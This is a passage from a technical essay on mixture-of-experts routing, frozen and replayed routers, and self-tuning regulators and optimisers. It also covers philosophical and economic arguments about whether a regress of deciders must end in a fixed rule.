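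The load figures fit poorly with the regress argument. An equal share would be 12.5%, but the busiest expert had about 45% with both the learned router and the frozen random one. So if imbalance is the problem, an unlearned router doesn't solve it. Nothing makes a random projection divide real text evenly, and its input representation keeps changing during training. Self-Routing was more even, but its routing is the more clearly learned of the two designs without trained router parameters. Mohamud and colleagues found that the numbers chosen for routing came to separate the experts' tokens more clearly than other parts of the representation did.

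### Learned once, then frozen

A designer can also let a router learn and then stop its learning partway through training. In StableMoE, which Damai Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022, a small network learns to imitate the router during the first part of training. The designer then freezes this copy, which chooses experts for the rest of the run. Xu, Hu and colleagues object that the copy must imitate a router that is still changing, and that if the imitation fails, training must start again.

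Their own design, Grouter, copies a model that has already finished training:

1. They trained a small network to predict, from the text alone, the weights that the first mixture-of-experts layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B gives its experts.
2. To use the network in a model with fewer experts, they merged experts that often ran on the same tokens by adding their rows of router weights.
3. They adjusted its last layer with a balance penalty on about 50 million tokens of the new training text.
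4. They froze it, worked out the routes for the new model's training data in advance and stored them.
5. They trained the new model with those routes, using the same ones in every layer.

Nothing in the new model can affect the stored routes or their weights. This protection resembles that of raw routing, except that here the router has also stopped learning. But if an expert in the source model had captured that model's router, Grouter would copy the result and make it permanent.

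The reported gains are very large. A model with 550 million parameters reached the best baseline's loss with 23.3% of the data, a 4.28-fold improvement in data efficiency. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the validation loss fell from 2.740 to 1.763, which corresponds to perplexity falling from 15.5 to 5.8. Knowing the routes in advance also let the researchers place data near the experts that would process it, which raised training speed by 15.5% to 33.5%.

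Freezing may not explain all of the improvement. Grouter's network is an encoder, a type of Transformer that normally reads a whole text at once. If it sees the tokens after the one it is routing, the routes could leak information about them, as in expert choice. A choice of 8 experts from 128 can carry up to 40 bits, more than enough to identify the next token. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility. The new model's average gain on six benchmarks was also only 2.80 points, which is modest for such a large drop in loss.

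On the other hand, the source router could not see later tokens, so an encoder learning to imitate it had little reason to use them. In a shorter test with 10 billion tokens, a decoder, which normally sees only earlier text, gave a loss of 3.342, close to the encoder's 3.318. Any leak from later tokens would therefore have lowered the loss only slightly by that point, though the full training runs were three to five times as long.

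Another test suggests that the source of the routes matters more than freezing the router. When Xu, Hu and colleagues copied the router from their own 550-million-parameter model instead of Qwen's, the new model did only about as well as with ordinary training. If the main benefit came from keeping the router fixed while the experts trained, this frozen router should have helped too.

### Hash layers and delayed routing in DeepSeek-V4

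Both versions of DeepSeek-V4 use hash routing, which isn't learned, in their first three mixture-of-experts layers and learned routing in all the layers above, 40 in the smaller version and 58 in the larger. In V3, the first few layers had no separate experts. The technical report doesn't explain why hashing suits these layers, but Mohamud's results suggest one reason. All three routers Mohamud measured used little more than two of the eight experts in the first two layers, and early representations may not yet differ enough for a router to separate them usefully.

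The loss sometimes spiked while the learned routers above were being trained, and returning to an earlier checkpoint didn't stop the spikes from recurring. DeepSeek traced them to extremely large values (outliers) in the mixture-of-experts layers and found that routing seemed to make these outliers worse. It describes a vicious cycle but doesn't explain the steps. One plausible version is that an update produces an extreme value, which distorts the next router's scores and sends tokens to experts that amplify the value.

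The remedy, called Anticipatory Routing, makes the routing lag behind the rest of the model. At training step $t$, the model computes its features with the current parameters $\theta_t$ but selects experts with the older parameters $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$. If the lag were ten steps, an update at step 100 would change the features immediately but could not affect the selection until step 110. To avoid keeping two copies of the model, the system fetches each batch of data early, computes its routes with the parameters at that time, and stores the routes until the batch is due.

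DeepSeek uses the lag only after a loss spike. When an automatic detector finds one, the system goes back a short way, switches Anticipatory Routing on for a while and then returns to normal training. Training takes about 20% longer while it is on, but the added time over the whole run is negligible. The company reports no loss of performance. It also limited the size of certain values inside the experts, and it gives no figures that separate the effects of the two measures. It says it is still an open question why they work.

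The router in this design keeps learning. An expert that shifts the representation can still attract more tokens, but the effect is delayed, which gives other updates time to correct it. The detector is also a regulator, but it monitors the loss, so it would miss any capture that left the loss unchanged.

### Replaying routes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. A language model first writes answers, and then training makes the better ones more likely. The two stages usually run in different programs, with slightly different rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can decide which of two nearly tied experts runs, so the training program may update experts that were not used to write the answer.

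Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared how the training and inference programs routed tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The two programs also gave the same tokens different probabilities, and this mismatch was more than twice as large as in a comparable model without experts.

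Their solution is to record which experts ran while the model was writing and to use the same ones in training. Let $I_i$ be 1 if expert $i$ ran during writing and 0 otherwise, and let $s_i$ be its current score in the training program. The expert's weight is then

$$g_i = \frac{I_i \exp(s_i)}{\sum_j I_j \exp(s_j)}$$

Suppose a layer runs two of three experts, and their scores are 2, 1.001 and 1 when the model generates text. In the training program, rounding changes the last two scores to 1 and 1.001. Ordinary training would switch from the second expert to the third, but replay keeps the first two, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The router still learns because these weights depend on its current scores.

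Ma and colleagues compared training with and without replay under GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The scores are each run's best result. "Collapse" here means training broke down, not load concentrating on a few experts.

| Model and task | Updates per batch of answers | Without replay | Step of collapse | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, mathematics | 1 | 62.23 | 60 | 71.83 |
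| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base version, mathematics | 1 | 61.69 | 105 | 70.73 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, mathematics | 8 | 48.84 | 120 | 68.05 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software repair | Not stated | 31.80 | 90 | 38.60 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | Not stated | 23.55 | 100 | 26.43 |

No run with replay collapsed, and replay slowed training by only 3.45%. Other remedies also worked in some settings. One, which corrects for the mismatch without changing the routing, kept the base model stable and reached 69.22, not far below 70.73.

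*Relax* (2026) reports a less dramatic result on the same model. Replay cut the mismatch by about 38% but did not change how rewards developed during training. Replay also added 32% to the time per step in one training system and 1.9% in another. It evidently helps most when training would otherwise become unstable.

Recorded routes also go out of date. To save computation, engineers often use one batch of answers for several updates, and the router changes with each update. If the new router would choose an expert that is missing from the recorded route, that expert gets no training from the batch. *PR2* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a small predictor to each router, which learns from earlier batches how the router's scores tend to change over the next few updates. The model uses the predicted route while writing its answers, and training replays that route.

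For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the table gives average scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Updates per batch of answers | No replay | Ordinary replay | Predicted routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.74 | 37.55 | 46.80 |
| 4 | 30.60 | 33.24 | 46.24 |
| 8 | 30.31 | 33.74 | 41.90 |

The gains over ordinary replay were much smaller on two other models, at 1.19 to 3.44 points on one and less than a point on the other. Even on Qwen, the predictor didn't change the routes much. With two updates per batch, the replayed experts exactly matched the current router's choice in 91.5% of cases by the end of training, compared with 88.8% with ordinary replay. That improvement seems too small to explain a nine-point gain, so the result needs repeating.

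Replay can also support deliberate changes in routing. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that tries alternative experts while the model generates text. Without replay, training might not run those experts again, so they would learn nothing from the attempt.

### What a router gives up when it stops learning

In these designs, whether a router is open to capture doesn't follow from whether it was learned. Under the regress argument it would, with learned routers open to capture and unlearned ones safe. Grouter learned its routes, but the model that uses them can't change them. Experts can still influence the choices of a frozen random router through the representation, even though that router has learned nothing.

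| Design | Can training the experts change which experts run? | Can the routes adapt to a new task? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash table | No | No |
| Frozen random router or Self-Routing | Yes, through the representation | Yes, if earlier layers keep training |
| Grouter | No | Only if someone retunes it |
| Anticipatory Routing | Yes, after the lag | Yes, after the lag |
| Routing replay | Yes, from the next batch of answers | Yes, from the next batch of answers |

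The last two columns largely match because, in these designs, the experts influence the selection through training and the selection also adapts usefully through training, so blocking that path stops both.

Fixing a router causes problems when the data or task changes. In the four-token example, the hash table gave expert A the first and fourth tokens. If the model moves to text in which the four tokens make up 10%, 45%, 35% and 10%, A's load falls to 20% and B's rises to 80%, and the table can't adjust. Grouter had a milder version of this problem. Without the extra tuning on the new training text, its load was severely unbalanced, which Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute to the difference between that text and the source model's data. They suggest that a frozen router would suit reinforcement learning because its choices can't drift, but they haven't tested whether it would still send tokens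 to the right experts after the model learned new skills.

Someone or something also has to decide when a frozen router should learn again. In Grouter, people decide, and in DeepSeek-V4, a detector switches the lag on and off. If a trained component made that decision, the regress argument would apply to it too.

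## Learned controllers set over learned controllers

A designer who can't find a good fixed rule may train the regulator instead, and may then train whatever regulates it. Researchers have built several such stacks, so we can check whether each added level fails the same way as the one below it. Whether it does depends largely on the objective used to train it.

### A coefficient that switches itself off

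The coefficient of a balance penalty is hard to choose by hand, so a designer might let training choose it. Let $L$ be the task loss, $B$ the measure of imbalance and $k$ the coefficient (not the $k$ of top-k selection). The total loss is

$$L + kB$$

The derivative of this total with respect to $k$ is $B$, which is always positive, so gradient descent lowers $k$ at every step.

In the earlier example of four experts with loads of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, $B$ is 1.2. If $k$ starts at 0.01, the learning rate is 0.001 and the loads stay the same, $k$ falls by 0.0012 per step and drops below zero on the ninth step. The total loss then rewards imbalance. The designer can forbid negative values, but $k$ then stays at zero and the regulator is off. Worse, $B$ grows with imbalance, so the regulator weakens fastest when the loads are most uneven.

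In this failure, $k$ falls because the penalty counts against the objective, and lowering $k$ is the easiest way to reduce the penalty. This differs from the collapse seen in routers, and it is not capture either, because $k$ would fall whichever module was ahead.

The standard repair is a Lagrange multiplier, which works like a price attached to a limit. The designer chooses a limit $c$ on imbalance and a step size $\rho$, and updates the coefficient by

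$$k \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; k + \rho\,(B - c)\bigr)$$

With $c = 1.05$ and $\rho = 0.01$, an imbalance of 1.2 raises $k$ by 0.0015 per step. If $B$ then falls to 1.0, $k$ declines by 0.0005 per step. $k$ can settle at a positive value only when $B$ equals $c$. It adapts throughout training, but the limit and the rule that sets the direction of the update stay fixed. Han and Zhong show that DeepSeek's bias rule belongs to the same family.

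The limit $c$ can't be learned by gradient descent on the same loss. The derivative of $L + k(B - c)$ with respect to $c$ is $-k$, so descent raises $c$ as long as $k$ is positive. Once $c$ exceeds $B$, $k$ falls back to zero, so training the limit recreates the original fault one level higher.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a learned router within a budget by using a multiplier that penalizes token use. The router decides whether a language model should reason at length before judging which of two answers is better. Such reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and code, and it uses many more tokens.

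The paper's equations leave the budget out of the multiplier's update. Taken literally, they would make the multiplier proportional to the cost whatever the budget was, so the budget could matter only when the researchers chose a final router on separate data. This may be an error in the formulas. A multiplier updated without the budget still discourages spending, but the update doesn't account for whether spending is already low enough.

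### Options and the cost of switching

Each option in hierarchical reinforcement learning has a policy that picks actions and a termination function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The meta-controller chooses again only when an option stops. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) showed how to train the options' policies and termination functions from the task's reward, without hand-set subgoals, while the meta-controller also learns.

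Let $Q(s,o)$ be the expected reward from continuing with option $o$ in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the expected reward from letting the meta-controller choose again. Training adjusts the termination probability according to the difference

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$$

If $A$ is negative, the option becomes more likely to stop there. If it is positive, the option becomes less likely to stop.

If a meta-controller always picks the best option, $V(s)$ equals the highest $Q$ in that state. $A$ is then never positive, so training can raise the termination probability but never lower it. Bacon and colleagues noticed that options tended to get shorter over time and explained that single actions are in theory enough to solve any task of this type. To counter this, they added a margin of 0.01 to $A$. If continuing is worth 0.995 and the best option is worth 1.000, the margin changes $A$ from −0.005,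 which favours stopping, to 0.005, which favours continuing.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, reinterpreted the margin as a switching cost. They began with an agent that maximises reward while keeping its total switching cost below a limit. Solving that problem directly took too much computation, so they set the weight on the switching cost by hand instead of adjusting it to meet the limit. Without a switching cost, options in their Atari games soon ended at every step. The table gives final scores for the version that counts only the immediate cost of a switch.

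| Switching cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A switching penalty of 0.02 gave the best score in all four games, but results were more erratic in a version that also counted future switching penalties. On Hero, that version scored 0 with a penalty of 0.005 and 19,745 with 0.03. Harb and colleagues point out that the effect of a penalty depends on the size of the rewards, so the same penalty can have a much stronger effect in one game than in another.

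An option can also fail in the opposite way, by never ending and taking over the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) still describes both failures as the main disadvantage of the option-critic and attributes them to badly chosen settings. Only the takeover by one option is collapse in the sense used here. When every option ends after one step, the load may be even, but the meta-controller has become an ordinary router that chooses at every step.

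### Whether better settings would help

Liu and Jing (2026) argue in *When Do Options Help?* that the drift towards stopping comes from the reward objective itself, so better settings can't remove its cause. They prove that if the meta-controller and the termination test use the same value estimates, training pushes the test towards ending every option at every step. But when the meta-controller would try an option that looks worse in order to learn about it, the test may keep the current option running because it looks better, so the alternative never gets tried. In the worst case, the reward lost this way grows linearly with time, but only logarithmically if control returns to the meta-controller at every step.

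Liu and Jing tested this in Four Rooms, a task Bacon and colleagues had also used, in which an agent must find its way to a goal in a grid of 104 cells divided into rooms joined by doorways. Adding options helped almost as much when every option was forced to end after one step as when termination was learned. With learned termination, the expected number of steps to the goal fell from 962.5 with one option to 117.4 with eight. With forced termination, it fell from 963.2 to 122.5.

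The extra options made up for a fault in the options themselves. Each option's policy explored very little, so in many states it kept choosing the first action that had looked good. A typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options there were. But different options failed in different states, so with more options there were few states where all of them failed. The last column of the table follows by subtraction.

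| Options | Every option fails | A good option exists, but the meta-controller picks a bad one | The meta-controller picks a good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% |

With eight options, choosing at random would have picked a good one in about 41% of states, so the learned meta-controller was only moderately better than chance.

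In another version of the task, the researchers repaired the options by making them take random actions 10% of the time in the second half of training. A single repaired option needed 55.4 steps, compared with 306.7 for a single unrepaired one. That was about as good as eight unrepaired options under a learned meta-controller, which needed 56.4. A regulator placed above that meta-controller would not have fixed the fault in the options.

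The grid is tiny, and the original settings made the options' policies unusually rigid. With the original reward, learned termination shortened the route by 12% to 24% with two options but lengthened it by 11% to 37% with eight. Experiments with neural networks showed no consistent effect. The proofs don't cover objectives that include a switching cost, which Liu and Jing call a stopgap because it keeps options running without removing the pressure to end them.

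### Learning the switching cost

If no single switching cost suits every task, a natural next step is to learn it. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) shows that training the cost on the agent's total return fails for the same reason as training $k$. The total return is the task reward minus the switching costs, so with the agent's behaviour held fixed, lowering the cost always improves the return, and the learned cost goes to zero.

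Their solution is to give the cost a target of its own, based on how much better the current option is than the best alternative:

$$y(s,o) = \max\Bigl(0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \neq o} Q(s,o')\Bigr)$$

If the current option is worth 10 and the best alternative 8, the target is 2. If the alternative improves to 11, the target falls to zero and the agent can switch freely. Each training update treats the target as a constant and moves the cost towards it. When the current option is the best, $A$ is zero under a meta-controller that always picks the best option, so only the cost gives the agent a reason to continue.

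They compared it in Four Rooms with fixed costs and with a method whose cost declines the longer an option has lasted.

| Switching cost | Steps to the goal | Average steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Declines with the option's duration | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Learned from the gap in value | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The method with the longest options produced by far the longest routes, so keeping options running is not a good goal in itself. In a second task, the agent steered a ball through a maze, and the researchers moved the goal after 250 attempts. Over the next ten attempts, the agent with the learned cost succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based one. Each method had only ten runs, and the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 27 to 38 percentage points.

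The learned cost needed no learned regulator above it, but people had to specify the formula for its target. The cost can also be captured, because its target depends on the estimated values of the options that the cost regulates. Suppose the current option is the best by 2 and an error raises its estimated value by 3. The target rises from 2 to 5, and the agent has more incentive to stay with that option even though it has not improved. Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the value estimates affect the cost directly. The cost also affects those estimates in turn, and the paper leaves open whether the two always converge when trained together.

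### A controller above a language model's routers

In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Shen and Henderson (2026) applied the option-critic to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. Each of its 24 layers has 32 experts, and the router selects four per token. The researchers added a learned controller to each layer. It limits the router to a set of 16 experts and decides at each token whether to keep or replace the set. If the set rarely changes, the other experts can stay out of the computer's fast memory.

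The system receives a reward for matching the predictions of a frozen copy of the original model and a fixed penalty for ending the current set. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and general knowledge in several languages (MMMLU).

| Version | Tokens at which the set changes, MATH | MATH | MMLU | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6% | 71.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% |
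| Controller, cost 0.02 | 4.1% | 64.0% | 72.5% | 59.5% |
| Controller, cost 0.03 | 1.3% | 58.5% | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Controller, cost 0.04 | 1.2% | 55.0% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| Only the 16 most-used experts | 0% | 53.5% | 55.5% | 42.0% |

(For the original model, the first figure is how often its own choices would require a new set of 16.)

Each score comes from a single training run and a test of 200 questions, which gives a margin of error of six or seven points. Shen and Henderson also trained the routers and small additions to the model alongside the controller. The version restricted to the most-used experts apparently had no such training, so the controller may not account for all of the difference. With sets of eight experts, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 27.5% even at the lowest cost.

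Even so, a learned controller above learned routers produced a usable model without a further learned regulator. Several fixed parts supported it, including the switching cost, the size of the set and the frozen copy that defined the reward. Optimising the reward alone was unsafe, because a model can match the original's predictions closely while writing repetitive text. To prevent this, the researchers drew each training token from a mixture that gave the frozen copy a weight of 20%.

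The experiment provides little evidence about balance among experts. The reward doesn't depend on load, and the researchers did not report how evenly the controller used the 32 experts. A controller that seldom changes its set can leave half of them idle for long stretches, which saves memory but is what a balancing rule is meant to prevent.

How fast the levels learn relative to each other can matter too. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that lowering the router's learning rate helped stabilise early training, although they warn that this doesn't work everywhere. Bacon and colleagues had the value estimates learn faster than the options that depended on them. People usually choose these speeds and keep them fixed, but training can also set them.

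### Optimisers that tune optimisers

Kartik Chandra and colleagues built stacks of this kind in *Gradient Descent* (2019), which they published in its final form in 2022. Suppose an optimiser changes a model's parameters by $-\alpha g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. The derivative of the next loss with respect to $\alpha$ is $-g_{t+1}\cdot g_t$, so a second optimiser can update the step size by

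$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \kappa\,(g_{t+1}\cdot g_t)$$

The step size $\alpha$ rises when two successive gradients point the same way, because the last step was too short, and falls when they point in opposite directions, because the step overshot. With gradients of 2 and then 1.5, and $\kappa = 0.001$, $\alpha$ rises by $0.001 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 0.003$. A third optimiser can tune $\kappa$ in the same way, and so on. The researchers' software computes the derivatives automatically for any number of stacked optimisers.

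The tested stacks combine Adam with SGD, the plain form of gradient descent. The right-hand column gives the accuracy of Adam alone with better fixed settings, apparently those the stack had found.

| Optimiser | Test accuracy | Adam alone with better settings |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with its usual settings | 91.09% | – |
| Adam, tuned by SGD, tuned by SGD | 92.74% | 93.74% |
| Adam, tuned by Adam | 94.35% | 94.75% |

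Both stacks beat ordinary Adam, but Adam alone did slightly better than either once it had the improved settings. The upper levels therefore helped find good settings but were not needed to maintain them.

A paper from 2017 had predicted that taller stacks would depend less on the numbers people choose, and Chandra and colleagues report that their experiments bore this out. This is awkward for the regress argument. The stack still ends in an unlearned number, as the argument requires, but the number matters less with each added level. A designer could choose it carelessly, within limits, and still get a good result. (A very large value could make the first updates so big that training fails before the lower levels adjust.)

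The result doesn't automatically carry over to balance among competing modules. Stacking works for step sizes because every level reduces the same loss, and reducing that loss doesn't push any level to switch itself off. Training a balance coefficient $k$ on $L + kB$ does push it towards zero, and extra levels speed this up. Its successive gradients, $B_t$ and $B_{t+1}$, are both positive, so an optimiser above it would keep raising its step size. If the imbalance measure stays at 0.2 (a different scale from the earlier example), $k$ starts at 0.01 and its step size is 0.001, the coefficient reaches zero in 50 steps. If a second optimiser tunes the step size with $\kappa = 0.01$, it reaches zero in 14.

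A designer could avoid this by tuning $k$ only for its effect on the task loss at the next step. Since the model's parameters move by $-\alpha(\nabla L_t + k\nabla B_t)$, the derivative of the next task loss with respect to $k$ is

$$-\alpha\,\nabla L_{t+1}\cdot\nabla B_t$$

The coefficient then rises when reducing the imbalance also helps the task, and falls when the two conflict. This regulator doesn't cancel itself, but it responds only to benefits of balance that appear within one step. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, neglected experts took about 800 steps on average to regain a modest weight. A regulator with such a short horizon could stop supporting these experts long before they helped with the task. A longer horizon would help, but the optimiser would then have to compute derivatives through many training steps.

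### Learned update rules

The update law can itself be learned. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that they had discovered a reinforcement-learning rule through training. A hand-designed rule specifies what an agent should predict, such as future reward, and how it should change its behaviour in response. In their system, a second network, the meta-network, takes an agent's experience as input and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. Some of those predictions have no preset meaning, so the system can discover useful quantities that people had not specified.

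Many agents learned in different environments by following the meta-network's targets. The researchers then adjusted the meta-network by gradient descent so that the agents would earn more reward after their updates. The resulting rule outperformed existing rules on the Atari games used to discover it. It also beat several leading hand-designed methods in other environments.

This rules out one reading of the regress argument, that people must design an agent's update rule by hand. But the researchers still chose the environments, the reward that counted as success, and the general form of the agents' loss, which measures the distance between their outputs and the targets. Ordinary gradient descent trained the meta-network, which no longer changed when new agents later used the rule. The study also did not involve modules competing for influence, so it is no evidence that a learned rule would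 keep such modules in balance.

### Networks that modify themselves

A self-referential network has no separate level above it, because it changes its own weights while it runs. Kazuki Irie and colleagues built a version in 2022. From each input, a weight matrix $W$ produces an output together with the ingredients of its own update: two vectors, called the key and the query, and a learning rate $\beta_t$. The matrix then changes by

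$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Here $k_t$ is the normalised key, $\bar v_t$ is the matrix's current output for the key, and $v_t$ is its output for the query. The update moves the output for the key towards the output for the query. Since $W$ generates all these quantities, it controls what changes and by how much.

The matrix doesn't control everything, however. The form of the equation never changes, and ordinary gradient descent trains the initial matrix $W_0$ across many tasks. A matrix that produced learning rates near zero would stop modifying itself. Nothing in the equation would prevent that, but the outer training would change $W_0$ if stopping led to worse results.

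Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber removed the outer gradient descent in work published the same year. Their system keeps several self-modifying candidates and gives more computing time to those that have earned more reward. The candidates learned to solve simple choice problems and small control tasks, and they improved how they modified themselves. The rule that allots computing time according to reward was the only part they could not rewrite.

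That rule selects for overall performance and has no target for load or influence. If a candidate contained competing modules and a regulator to balance them, a change that disabled the regulator would survive whenever it raised the measured reward. Any harm from the loss of balance would count against the candidate only if it lowered the measured reward before selection.

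## Where a regress of deciders can stop

Kirsch and Schmidhuber's system could rewrite almost all of itself, but there was one rule it could not change. Philosophers and economists have long asked whether every chain of deciders must end in a similar fixed rule. Their answers help show how much the regress argument can prove.

### Rules that something has to carry out

In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, Carroll (1895) imagined a conversation about a simple proof. Its premises are (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Its conclusion is (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, so Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles adds (D) that if A,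 B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, Achilles's notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps.

Each new premise gives the Tortoise one more statement to consult, but at some point it has to draw the conclusion. In the same way, a file containing the instruction "lower the bias of any expert with too many tokens" does nothing until a processor runs it.

Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the view that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. Planning is also an act, so it would need earlier planning, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that the view was absurd.

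*Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (Mongin, 2000) replies that an infinite regress doesn't refute a theory by itself. Game theorists often assume that every player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on forever, but they can define this "common knowledge" in a single finite statement. Mongin calls a regress harmless if it converges. But the endless conditions in his example can all hold at once, whereas the endless acts in Ryle's regress must happen one after another. Mongin suggests that each stage of a person's reasoning might take very little time. That wouldn't help a computer, which needs some minimum time for every step.

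The claim that a regress ends in a fixed rule has two readings. The trivial reading is that some outermost process, such as gradient descent or the processor's arithmetic, is always unlearned. The substantive reading is that an unlearned rule has to specify balance itself, for example by making equal load the target.

Carroll's dialogue supports at most the trivial reading. It shows that something has to carry out a rule, and a learned part can do that. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, took the dialogue to mean that learning to infer is learning to do something. A trained router likewise multiplies its input by its weights without first deciding whether to follow them. Defending the substantive reading therefore requires a separate argument that a learned specification of balance would fail.

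### Deciding how to decide

Economists meet the regress when they account for the cost of thinking. Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996) uses $P$ for an ordinary decision problem and $F(P)$ for the problem of how much effort to spend on it. Suppose a buyer expects to lose $80 by choosing a supplier at random, each hour of research halves that loss, and an hour costs $15. The total cost is $80 with no research, $55 after one hour, $50 after two and $55 after three, so the buyer should stop after two hours.

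But working that out also takes time, which creates a third problem, $F(F(P))$, and so on. Conlisk asks why someone who can't solve $P$ perfectly should be able to solve $F(P)$, which is often harder. He sees no reason to expect such sequences to converge often. In practice, he advises economists to stop at $F(P)$, at least initially. Stopping there is convenient for the economist, but it doesn't answer Lin's (2014) question of what would make it rational for the decision-maker to stop at any particular level.

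Conlisk suggests that something other than optimisation has to end the chain, such as learning or adaptation. A buyer could start with a habit of researching for one hour and adjust it after good or bad purchases, without calculating the best amount. This reverses the regress argument, because learning ends the chain that calculation would continue.

Mongin describes a case, adapted from a model he published with Bernard Walliser in 1988, in which the regress provably fails to converge. A firm chooses its output according to the wage it pays. Suppose its best rule is to make 100 units when the wage is low and 60 when it is high. The firm also pays programmers to work out its rules, and a rule with more distinct decisions costs more.

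When the wage is low, the firm can get the same output more cheaply from the rule "always make 100", and when the wage is high, from "always make 60". The best second-level rule is therefore to choose between these two rules according to the wage. But that rule also contains two distinct decisions, so the firm replaces it at the third level for the same reason, and again at every level after that. The regress converges only if the original rule gives the same output at every wage.

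However, the firm's output in this example is the same at every level, provided that equally simple rules cost the same. It makes 100 units at the low wage and 60 at the high one, even though the rules do not settle. Mongin treats convergence of the rules as the more natural test, but settled behaviour may be enough for a regulator. He also notes that the result would change completely if the wage did not affect the costs at every level, and he presents the result as an argument against optimisation rather than an impossibility theorem.

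### An endless hierarchy that is well defined

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether the list of things an agent could do is ever complete. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a bet that pays $200 only if a certain 500-digit number is not prime. The agent could also test the number before choosing. It may not know how hard the test is, so it could investigate that first, but it may also be unsure how to investigate.

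Let $S$ be everything the agent is uncertain about, and let $D(S)$ be the set of procedures it could follow, each of which either acts at once or carries out computations about $S$ first. New procedures bring new uncertainty, which brings further procedures. Lipman looks for a point at which this stops, meaning a set of options $D$ with

$$D = D(S)$$

where $S$ already covers all the agent's uncertainty about the options in $D$. Every way of reconsidering the choice is then already on the list.

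Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on usually leave out some procedures, even if the levels continue forever. For example, a procedure could investigate a question from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on through every finite level. No finite level contains this procedure, but it becomes possible once all the finite levels exist, so the list must continue past them. Lipman numbers the later levels with ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers, and proves that the list stops growing at some level $\alpha$.

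The reason is easiest to see when each computation has only countably many possible results and uses information from only countably many levels. ("Countable" means that one could list the items as first, second, third and so on.) A single procedure then has countably many possible histories, so it uses at most countably many levels. Any countable collection of levels below the first uncountable ordinal has an upper bound that is also below it. Every procedure available there was thus already available lower down, and nothing new appears. In general, level $\alpha$ is high enough exactly when every available procedure $d$ satisfies

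$$\mathrm{cf}(\alpha) > \max\{\kappa,\ \#H_d\}$$

Here $\mathrm{cf}(\alpha)$, the cofinality of $\alpha$, is the length of the shortest sequence of lower levels that increases to $\alpha$. The number of histories $d$ can produce is $\#H_d$, and $\kappa$ limits how many levels one computation can use.

This version of the proof needs the limit $\kappa$, though $\kappa$ may be infinite. Without it, the agent could ask about every subset of $S$, and since a set always has more subsets than members, the options would outgrow any description of the agent's uncertainty about them. Lipman also assumes that adding options doesn't change how the agent sees the old ones, and that every history of computation has finite length, although a procedure may never halt. If each computation has finitely many results, the number of steps is limited and $\kappa$ is finite, then the ordinary levels 1, 2, 3 and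 so on are enough.

An endless hierarchy can therefore be well defined, because the economist constructs it and the agent never has to work through it. The agent takes the option it perceives as best from one very large set. Lipman assumes this last step instead of deriving it, so it serves as the fixed rule. He agrees that the agent's perceptions may be badly wrong, and his proof gives no method for constructing the hierarchy for a real agent. No procedure can remove all the uncertainty about itself.

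Lipman's result doesn't contradict Mongin's example, because Lipman shows that the set of options settles, while Mongin's example concerns the best rule at each level. Lipman's theorem removes the objection that an endless hierarchy of regulators is incoherent, but it gives no reason to expect such a hierarchy to keep modules in balance.

### A monitor who keeps what is left

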